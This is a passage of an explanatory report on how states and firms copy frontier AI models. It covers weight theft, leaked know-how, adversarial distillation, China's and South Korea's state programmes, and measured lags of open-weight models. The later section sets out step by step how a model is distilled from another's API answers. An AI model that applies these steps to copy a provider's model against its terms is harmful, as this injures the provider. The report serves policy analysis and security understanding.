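# How states try to copy frontier AI systems, and why a leading model becomes a target and a template

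## What a frontier AI system consists of and what counts as copying it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. The best-known in 2026 are OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, all American. Models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are some months behind by the US government's measure. Frontier models write software, answer scientific questions and find flaws in computer systems, so governments regard them as strategic assets as well as products. A government or company that lacks one can try to build an equivalent, train its own model on the outputs of an existing one (distillation), or steal the files and knowledge behind it. In public debate, people tend to call all of these "copying", and they often disagree about what the copier took, how well the result works and who ordered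 it.

An invented example helps distinguish the meanings. Calder, an American company, sells access to a model named Osprey. Eleven months later Brenta, a company in another country, releases a model named Plover, and a newspaper reports that Brenta "copied Osprey".

### How developers make a model and sell access to it

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output by calculating with a very large set of numbers, called weights. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains that training on many examples determines the values of these weights.

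The longest stage is pretraining. Developers gather text and use software to split it into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. NTIA puts the number of tokens for a large language model in the trillions. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is close to zero when p is close to 1, and large when p is small. The program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this step over the whole body of text. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal of language, fact and code but often fails to follow a simple instruction.

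Two further stages of training make the model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers assemble requests paired with good answers and train the model further on those. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task without an example answer to imitate, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a second model trained on people's preferences, or an automatic check, such as a set of tests for code. For longer tasks, developers build training environments, which are software workspaces with tasks and graders where the model can run commands and try again after an error.

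Calder's customers use Osprey through an API, a paid interface that connects their software to the model. The model runs on Calder's own computers, so customers receive its answers but never the model itself. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) notes that such an interface hides the training data, the architecture and the next-token probabilities from users. Many providers also hide or summarise the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the weights for anyone to download, though they may keep the data and know-how behind them private.

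### The parts a copier might want

| Part | Can a copier take it as a file? | Can outsiders learn it by observation? | What must the copier still build or buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Barely: answers show behaviour, not the numbers | Computers to run them |
| Training code | Yes | Hardly at all | A version that fits the copier's own machines |
| Data and training environments | Yes, though the volume is large | In part, through the model's answers | New tasks and graders for the next model |
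| Engineering know-how | In part, from code and documents | In part, from publications and the model's visible behaviour | A team able to apply it |
| Computing hardware | No | Only its rough scale | Chips, power and data centres |
| Software around the model (tools, search, safety filters) | Yes | Largely, by using the product | Little; competent engineers can write their own |

People worry most about the weights because they are so expensive to produce. In its 2024 report on securing model weights, the research organisation RAND described them as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting "that one file". Anyone who obtains the file and has enough computers can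 run the model the same day.

Know-how, by contrast, is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, defines this knowledge as the novel techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems, from ways of cleaning data to ways of running a finished model cheaply. Some of it takes tens of thousands of lines of code to express, but some is tiny. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The techniques also differ in how easily outsiders can detect them. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in a model's answers, but competitors noticed and reverse-engineered the general idea of reasoning models, which work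 through a problem at length before answering.

The money value of this knowledge is easy to underrate. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 because of better algorithms alone. A stolen weight file gives its holder one model of one date, while a stolen method can improve every model the holder trains afterwards. But the method is worth little to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. (The two overlap somewhat, since access to weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them.)

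Hardware is the one part of the system that no one can copy. It has to be bought, rented, smuggled or manufactured. It is also easy to overlook. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare that figure with analysts' estimates that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. If Brenta's engineers obtained all of Calder's training code but had a tenth of its chips, they would have copied something valuable but still be unable to produce Osprey.

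### Four degrees of replication

Computer scientists had sorted out degrees of copying before ChatGPT appeared. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, wrote O for the original model and Ô for the copy, and defined a series of goals from the strictest to the loosest:

- Exact extraction: Ô has the same architecture and the same weights as O.
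- Functional equivalence: Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible input x.
- Fidelity: Ô agrees with O as often as possible on inputs from some chosen range, mistakes included.
- Task accuracy: Ô gives as many correct answers as possible, whether or not O gave them too.

Definitions of copying designed for classifiers, which pick one label from a list, are too strict for models that write essays and programs, because these tasks have no single right output. The debate over frontier models needs a looser scale with four degrees: an identical copy, a model equal across most tasks, a model equal on selected tasks, and a model that imitates only style.

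Brenta has an identical copy of Osprey if it holds Osprey's weight file. It cannot get such a copy by asking Osprey questions and studying the answers, even in principle. In the common type of network that Jagielski and colleagues studied, multiplying the weights that feed into a unit by a positive constant and dividing the weights that lead out of it by the same constant leaves the network's output unchanged. Countless different sets of weights therefore behave identically, and an outsider cannot tell which set Calder's computers hold. So if investigators found Osprey's exact weights inside Plover, they could rule out both independent work and training on Osprey's answers, and would be looking for a theft or a leak.

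Equality across most tasks is harder to establish, because evaluators can test only a sample of them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a statistical model borrowed from school examinations. It gives each AI model a capability number θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the AI model succeeds at the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. On an overall assessment, CAISI (2026) placed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 broadly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. Because a follower may match only an older model in this way, its lag is usually more informative than a statement that it has "caught up". The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in a follower's. A single capability number also hides how much a model's performance varies between kinds of task.

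The choice of tests can hide much of the gap between two models, as happened with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) tested in April. In one mathematics contest, the model solved 97% of problems, against 92% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished software test, it scored 44% against Opus 4.6's 60%. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were two months old, but on CAISI's set it resembled GPT-5, which was eight months old. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, notes that DeepSeek's own technical report put the lag at roughly three to six months. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, which a developer picking benchmarks for a launch doesn't have to do. All these figures measure how alike the models are, but they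 don't show how DeepSeek reached its scores, since a team working alone could in theory get the same ones.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a starker example of a model that matches leading American models only on selected tasks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 found that K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot had published. But when the British and American testing institutes tested K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it achieved full control of the target program in none of 41 cyberattack tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average.

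The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation for the gap in cyber skills. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive cyber requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few of that kind. This is consistent with the gap, but a developer that had put little effort into cyber skills would show the same one. The institutes also ran the American models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do.

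The weakest form of copying reproduces only a model's style. Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models, of 1.5 to 13 billion weights, on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the results blind on 255 prompts and rated roughly 70% of the imitators' outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of knowledge, coding and factual recall, the imitators scored no higher than the base models they started from, and sometimes lower. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style. When asked about a technical point in machine learning, one imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong throughout.

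Narrow copying worked much better in the same study. When the researchers trained models only on about 6,000 ChatGPT-generated questions and answers about encyclopaedia facts, accuracy on that kind of question rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. The researchers attributed the failure of broader copying to the weak base models they used in 2023, so the study does not show that a strong developer in 2026 would copy only the style. Evaluators who lack the expertise or time to check an answer will still mistake style for substance.

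Suppose Plover matches Osprey on the coding tests in Brenta's launch announcement, falls well short on new ones, and shares none of its weights. Brenta may have copied some of Osprey's coding skills, but it did not copy the weights file or the model as a whole. The scores also don't show whether Brenta used Osprey at all, because two models can both give correct answers without having anything else in common. If the models made many of the same odd mistakes, that would be better evidence that Plover was derived from Osprey.

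### Three degrees of state involvement

The newspaper's "they" has to be defined as carefully as its "copied". An activity is state-directed if a government orders it, as when a ministry instructs Brenta to reproduce Osprey. It is state-supported if a government funds or encourages it, for example by paying Brenta to train on Osprey's answers. It is state-tolerated if a government knows of it and does not stop it, as when a ministry learns that Brenta's staff are querying Osprey through false accounts and does nothing.

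The choice of label has consequences. Australia's 2020 statement on international law, which the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE reproduces, gives three examples of conduct attributable to a state: acts of a state organ, acts of persons exercising governmental authority, and acts of others under the state's direction or control. Toleration is not among them, and funding alone does not clearly qualify. The think tank interface uses "state-backed" more broadly, for conduct that a state has at least encouraged. Brenta's conduct could therefore be called state-backed in a policy paper without being attributable to the state under Australia's test.

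Most public claims about copied AI models concern companies. The September 2026 US advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, accuses six firms and says only, on the government's role, that they acted "Likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly reads that as "awareness, not direction", and the word "likely" hedges even the awareness. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official notices for The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They found government documents that encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, but none that instructs companies to distil American models. Encouraging distillation in general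 is a kind of state support, but it does not extend to distilling a foreign provider's model against that provider's terms.

Part of the reason is probably that a provider sees accounts, payments and patterns of requests, which at best identify a customer and an employer. An order from a ministry would not appear in Calder's records, so proof of one would have to come from intelligence, which agencies seldom publish. Companies also have enough reason to copy a model without being ordered to, because a better model brings in more sales.

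The boundary between company and state is blurred. Uren, writing about Chinese hacking rather than AI, describes private firms that build attack networks for commercial reasons and may sell them to several customers, and one firm that worked for dozens of police and security bureaus without any sign of a central plan. Financial ties can also make a company look state-directed when it may not be. The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute* reports that four founders of Z.ai worked on a project part-funded by an institute that Britain's MI5 links to China's Ministry of State Security. It is unclear what the founders knew of that link, and the Chinese embassy in London called MI5's allegations "baseless". A research grant that began in 2018 is also no evidence that anyone ordered the copying of a model years later.

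At least one detailed allegation of state direction concerns hardware. In *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*, Buckley and Barnes cite anonymous current and former officials from several governments who say that China's Ministry of State Security set up a team, reporting to the minister, that helps Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. China has rejected the espionage claims in a related case as "pure fabrication".

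### The model as target and the model as template

A leading model can be both a target for rival states and a security concern to them. A rival may want to take it, damage it or keep others from using it. In *After Mythos*, a policy memo prompted by Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company judged too dangerous to release, Rosen and Covino list weights, algorithmic insights, training data and physical infrastructure as things a state might go after. With these, they argue, an adversary could replicate American capabilities, shorten its own research or exploit weaknesses in systems already in use. Mahmood (2026), in written testimony to a US congressional committee, named both Chinese AI companies and "state-backed operatives" as would-be thieves. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that in September 2026 China's minister of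 state security named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as cybersecurity risks to his country, but did not allege that anyone had used either against it.

A model is a template when it shows others what is possible or how to achieve it, or gives them material to build from, and none of this requires a break-in. Rosen and Covino recommend tighter security for weights, and in the same memo say it is "only a matter of time" before American adversaries have Mythos-level capabilities.

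Measures that protect a model as a target do much less to stop others from using it as a template. Calder can keep Osprey's weights in a guarded building so that Brenta can't run the model, and it can stop selling access so that Brenta can't collect new answers to train on. But Calder has already announced that Osprey repairs faulty software without human help, so Brenta's managers now know that money spent on that problem can produce results.

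## State programmes to build an equivalent system

Suppose the government of Brenta's country decides to pay for an equivalent of Osprey. It can't give Brenta a finished model, but it can provide most of the inputs: chips, electricity, money, training data and a guaranteed first customer. It can also keep foreign models out of the home market so that people use the domestic one even if it is weaker. Several governments already do some of this. None of it requires access to an American model, although the teams they fund may borrow from abroad anyway, as South Korea's government discovered.

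### What a government can supply, and what runs short

Money is the easiest of these inputs for a government to provide, but it is rarely enough on its own. A team with a large grant but no chips cannot train a model, and extra data does little to help a team whose computers are already fully occupied.

In most programmes the scarcest input is chips. Engineers measure the computing that goes into a model by counting arithmetic operations:

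operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

A government can raise the first two terms by buying more chips or newer ones. The third depends on the skill of the engineers. Raising the fourth takes time, during which the leading developers make further progress.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates this total at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, and labels both figures speculative. Its estimates for three Chinese models from the following winter (DeepSeek-V3.2, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5) range from 4.2 to 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly a tenth of GPT-5's total and a hundredth of Grok 4's. On Epoch's index of general capability, however, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 and Grok 4 scored 147.4. A capable team can evidently produce a strong model despite a shortage of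 chips, but the shortage limits how many experiments it can run beforehand and how many customers it can serve afterwards. The training totals don't include either of these uses.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the US embargo on advanced chips was his company's problem, and that money never had been. To relieve the shortage, the Chinese government would have to get chips made at home or find another way to obtain foreign ones.

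A government also cannot easily create expertise by decree. The Korean startup Upstage planned to recruit scholars from Stanford and New York University for its state-backed model, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026).

### China's orders and its companies' choices

China's central government sets broad goals and leaves most of the building to companies. The State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 called on ministries and provinces to spread AI through industry, research and public services. Neither document instructs a company to reproduce a particular American model.

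The Chinese state invests heavily in hardware. The third phase of the national chip fund began in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan, and a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025. Some city governments also issue computing vouchers, which reduce what smaller companies pay to rent computers. These measures are state support in the sense used earlier, because they make models cheaper to build without determining what anyone builds.

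The government comes closer to giving orders on domestic chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had told data centres built with state money to use only domestic AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from early-stage projects. Such a rule gives Chinese chipmakers the secure market they need to improve. In the short run it probably slows model developers, who have to adapt their software to less capable hardware. The reported rule applied to state-funded projects, so a company spending its own money had more freedom. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia chips.

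Beijing also controls who may own and fund AI companies. According to a column in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, the authorities recently stopped a $2 billion bid by Meta for the Chinese startup Manus and ordered Moonshot AI to seek approval before accepting foreign venture capital. The column, which draws partly on Reuters, adds that the commerce ministry had met technology companies to discuss restrictions on their best models, including export bans. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had also advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

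In these cases the state directs ownership and movement, while the companies still do the technical work. The controls keep people and models in China but cut companies off from some foreign investors. That trade makes sense for a government that has plenty of its own money and worries more about losing expertise.

Companies still make many of the important decisions about their models. Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through an API, whereas DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have published the weights of their main models, so there was evidently no uniform instruction on release. Research priorities also seem to come from the companies. Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model development, told the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum, whose audience included policymakers, that "self-evolution", meaning AI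 that improves itself, would be the year's biggest trend. One speech is weak evidence, but in this case an engineer was telling officials where the field was going.

### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea's state programme is easier to study than China's because its ministry held a public competition and had to explain who lost. The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the project in June 2025. It aimed to produce a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI, and planned to eliminate some of them at each stage until two remained.

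The ministry wanted an independent model as well as a good one. According to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, the ministry's guidance required a domestic model whose developers had done everything from design to pretraining themselves, and excluded models made by fine-tuning a foreign one. Koreans called this building "from scratch", but the phrase was imprecise. A developer can borrow a published design, code or trained weights, and the guidance did not make clear which of these would disqualify a team.

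The argument peaked in January 2026 over Naver Cloud. AJP's *Naver's sovereign AI plan questioned over use of China's open-source technology* reported that Naver's model contained a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. An encoder turns images, video or sound into numbers that the model's language part can process. The ministry eliminated Naver on 15 January. The Asia Business Daily noted that test scores alone would have eliminated only NC AI.

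Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung gave the reasons at a briefing transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). He said that developers often use external encoders and that the ministry encouraged open-source software, but that Naver had taken the encoder weights as they were and kept them frozen, without further training. At a minimum, he said, developers had to initialise the weights (start them from fresh values) and train them themselves, without "free-riding on someone else's training experience". Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small, but by then the evaluation had closed.

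Upstage and SK Telecom also drew criticism for how they credited the work they relied on. The experts treated this as an ethical shortcoming, not a technical failure, and the ministry found that every team except Naver had designed and trained its own model. However, *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy*, in The Asia Business Daily, cites one industry representative who says that all five teams appeared to have started from Chinese architectures, some with few changes. The representative is anonymous, but the newspaper itself reports that none of the five presented an entirely independent design.

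Whether Naver deserved to lose depends on why a country wants independence. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University told Digital Today that what matters is the right to modify and operate a model, whoever trained its parts. On that view Naver did little wrong, because Alibaba cannot disable a file that Naver has already downloaded under an open licence. But a country that also wants engineers who could build the next model without help has reason to insist that they do the training. Ryu's remark about free-riding suggests that the ministry cared about this too, and engineers who use a frozen encoder don't get the experience of training one.

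Later that month, as the ministry sought another team to fill the gap, a senior official confirmed that applicants could use open models but had to prove their own ability, for instance with loss logs. These logs record the penalty described earlier, −log p, during training. A model with fresh random weights spreads its predictions almost evenly over its vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, each gets a probability near 1/100,000, and the penalty starts at about 11.5 (using natural logarithms). The penalty starts far lower if the model begins with someone else's trained weights. A loss log is therefore decent evidence of where the weights came from, provided the developer hasn't doctored it.

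Naver and NC AI declined to try again, and Motif Technologies, a startup that stressed its original architecture, took the vacant place. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert assessment for 35 and user evaluation for 25. Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of benchmarks, which was the highest score for any model from outside the United States and China. The ministry still eliminated Motif in August because it rated lower on usability and likely use by industry. That choice is defensible for a government that wants companies and public offices to adopt the model, but it worked against the goal of matching the frontier.

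The ministry's own figures show that the project has missed that goal so far. On the same index, the best Korean model scored 32 in January against 51 for GPT-5.2, and 47 in August against 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to 이 (2026), in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. Dividing the scores, which is a crude way to treat such an index, shows Korea moving from 63% of the leader's score to 75% in seven months. That is progress, but the August score belongs to Motif, which had just lost its place in the project. The teams had chosen their own target models, and when asked about the gap in January, Ryu said that some teams had reached 100% or more of their targets' performance.

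The size of the state's contribution helps explain the result. Each surviving team was to receive about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026, at a cost of around 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team, a ministry official says in Seoul Shinmun's *한국 대표 독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 3파전…모티프 탈락* (2026). A B200 can perform roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. Running at 40% of that speed for all six months, a team's chips would complete about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, three times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only a fifth of its estimate for GPT-5. That would leave no chips for experiments. Companies can add their own resources, and some have raised more from the state by other routes. The Asia Business Daily's *Can the Four Dokpamo Challengers Overcome Originality Controversy and Surge Ahead?* reports that Upstage won approval for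 560 billion won of equity from the National Growth Fund.

The government has since concluded that the contest will not produce a frontier model. It plans a second programme, to begin in March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state investment that participating companies must match. According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), 3.9 trillion won would go on 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data. President Lee Jae Myung called a Korean model "a national strategic asset" when he presented a budget in November 2026 that parliament had yet to pass (The Straits Times, *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*, 2026).

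The original contest continues, with two finalists due in February 2027 and a more modest aim. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said he wanted to bring its models closer to the open-weight models in use worldwide (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). He justified the new programme partly by the cybersecurity threats that had become plain since Claude Mythos. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University doubts that the country needs both programmes, since companies and public bodies would probably choose the stronger model once it existed. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that in any such programme the government sets its target at the start, and the frontier has moved by the time the model is ready.

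### Other countries

Few other countries have come as close. The United Arab Emirates made an early attempt when its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-40B in 2023. The model scored 103.5 on Epoch AI's index, against about 126 for the version of GPT-4 released two months earlier, and Epoch estimates that it used about a ninetieth as much computing as GPT-4. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that the next advance in cyber capability on the scale of Mythos is unlikely to come from outside the United States or China. It advises middle powers to work together on information and crisis response, and some may seek access through one of the two leaders.

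Much less is publicly known about Russia, Iran and North Korea. Sberbank, a state-controlled Russian bank, develops a family of language models called GigaChat, and the Russian technology company Yandex has its own. Iranian officials presented a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025. As far as is publicly known, North Korea has released no general-purpose model that outsiders could test. South Korea came third in the country ranking that its government cited in August 2026, so any Russian, Iranian or North Korean model in that ranking must have scored below South Korea's best. This doesn't rule out a secret system, since rankings include only models that evaluators can access. But there is no credible public evidence that any of the three countries has built an equivalent of a current frontier model.

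### Measuring the lag

Most measurements of how far followers trail the leader use open-weight models, because anyone can test them. Chinese companies now make the strongest open-weight models, so people often treat these measurements as China's lag. That is a reasonable approximation, though it leaves out Chinese models with private weights.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged the best models in the world by about four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, the researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score on their index and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The time since that date is the lag for that day, and the published estimate is the average of these daily lags.

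The measured lag depends on what counts as "clearly better". Because every score is uncertain, the researchers resampled their benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead of the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations, a lenient rule that favours the follower. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5). Its range of uncertainty, from about 148 to 159, overlaps heavily with Gemini's, so the rule could treat the two as level. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the average lag grew from four months to six.

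Epoch AI gives two reasons why even that estimate of the gap may be too low. Developers of open models seem to tune them harder for public tests, and the leading American companies don't always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, tried to measure the first effect by comparing public benchmarks with private ones, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version.

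The estimated lag also depends on the choice of index. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), used the Artificial Analysis index and measured the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score. It estimated that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June, but the method does not account for uncertainty.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, is the fullest public measurement for cyber skills. The institute gave each model 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also had each model make ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The institute thinks this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its summary says that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the frontier by four to seven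 months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On the network attack, though, V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier, so V4-Pro's lag on that test was longer than the summary suggests.

| Measurement | Follower | Roughly level with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best open model each day | Varies by day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
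| Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 (yaroslavvb) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Separate cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Separate cyber tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
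| Furniture-assembly test, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | Open models | Not stated | About 7 months |
| Cyber index, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier of spring 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI regards its network result as the weaker evidence, because it has few such simulations and they contain no defenders trying to stop the attack. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underrated them. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, compared with an estimated $46 for the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro, which is also open.

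The two newest figures for the gap, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, are longer than the spring figure of four months. They don't show that the gap has widened, because they cover cyber skills and spatial reasoning, whereas the earlier figure was an average over many kinds of task. Several of these comparisons also leave out part of the frontier. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in cyber skill that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models.

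### Why a short lag doesn't reveal how a model was made

Plover appeared eleven months after Osprey. Brenta might have begun work two years earlier, using published research, and finished later than Calder. It might have started on the day Calder announced Osprey and trained Plover on Osprey's answers. Or it might have stolen Calder's training code and then waited months for enough chips to use it. The lag would be eleven months in each case, because it depends only on two release dates and a set of test scores. Companies also choose when to release a model, so a delay of a few months by either company would change the lag even if the engineers' work were the same.

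General progress in algorithms can explain much of how a follower matches a leader with far less computing, though American commentators often treat the saving as evidence of copying. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of the computing of GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier, and it scored higher. At the RAND researchers' rate of one halving every eight months, better algorithms would cut the computing needed over 21 months by a factor of 2^(21/8), or a little more than six, which is nearly the whole saving.

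Kimi K2.5 is harder to explain by average algorithmic progress. It came less than six months after GPT-5, scored within two points of it and used about an eleventh of the computing. Algorithms improving at the average rate would account for a factor of about 1.6, leaving a factor of about seven. Distillation could explain the rest, but so could unusually good engineering, heavy tuning for public tests, or an error in the estimate of GPT-5's computing, which is speculative. Companies also differ widely in how efficiently they use their chips. On the same estimates, Grok 4 used over seven times as much computing as GPT-5 and scored lower.

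To tell these histories apart, an investigator needs evidence from inside the process: training records, the origin of the data, or the accounts a developer used to query other models. Even South Korea's ministry, which could demand technical reports from teams that depended on it, concentrated on where the weights came from. But a team can start with random weights, do all the training itself, show a flawless loss log and still have taken much of its training text from another company's model.

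## How a model is copied from its answers

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is mostly routine engineering. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body founded by leading American developers, describes it as an efficient way to transfer capabilities from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student". Developers distill their own models to make versions that cost less to run, and OpenAI offers tools for its customers to do it, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank. US officials call the practice adversarial distillation when a company does it without the provider's permission and against its terms, usually on a large scale. The technical steps are the same with or without permission. In the invented example, Osprey would be the teacher and Plover the student, and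 Brenta would need only a paid account from Calder.

### From a list of prompts to a trained student

Brenta's engineers begin by choosing prompts, which largely determine what Plover will learn. Experiments by Gudibande and colleagues (2023) showed that imitators improve mainly on the kinds of question they are trained on, so a team that wants mathematical skill has to ask mathematical questions. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in *O1 Replication Journey*, an attempt to copy the skills of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They collected Olympiad-level problems and dropped any that relied on an image, lacked a labelled answer or asked for a proof. The remaining problems had numerical answers, which a program can check. A team that runs short of prompts can show a model a few sample questions and ask it for similar ones.

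A program then sends the prompts through the API and stores the answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that the appeal is being able to reuse the answer to one expensive query. Brenta pays for an answer once and can use it to train Plover and every later model.

Some of the answers will be wrong, so the engineers filter them. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the final number with the known answer and discard mismatches. For code, it can run tests. Essays and plans have no such check, so the engineers may have another model score them and keep the best. The student then learns only from the teacher's answers that pass the filter, which is one way it can beat its teacher on a narrow test.

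The training is supervised fine-tuning, described earlier, but with the teacher's answers in place of human ones. Huang and colleagues first trained their model on existing solutions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten in longer, step-by-step form, which got it used to the format. They then trained it on the answers they had collected from o1.

A fair test needs problems that are not in the training data. It also needs the student's score from before training, because otherwise no one can tell how much the teacher's answers added.

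### The loss, and what an API leaves out

The original method of distillation uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, which text alone does not show. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, then at Google, worked with classifiers whose internal numbers they could read, and noticed that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers are informative. A good image classifier that sees a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but it gives "carrot" a far smaller one. A student model can learn something about which objects look alike from this difference, but not from the label "BMW" alone.

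In a language model, the same idea applies to the next token. The teacher calculates a score vᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, and the student calculates its own score zᵢ. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

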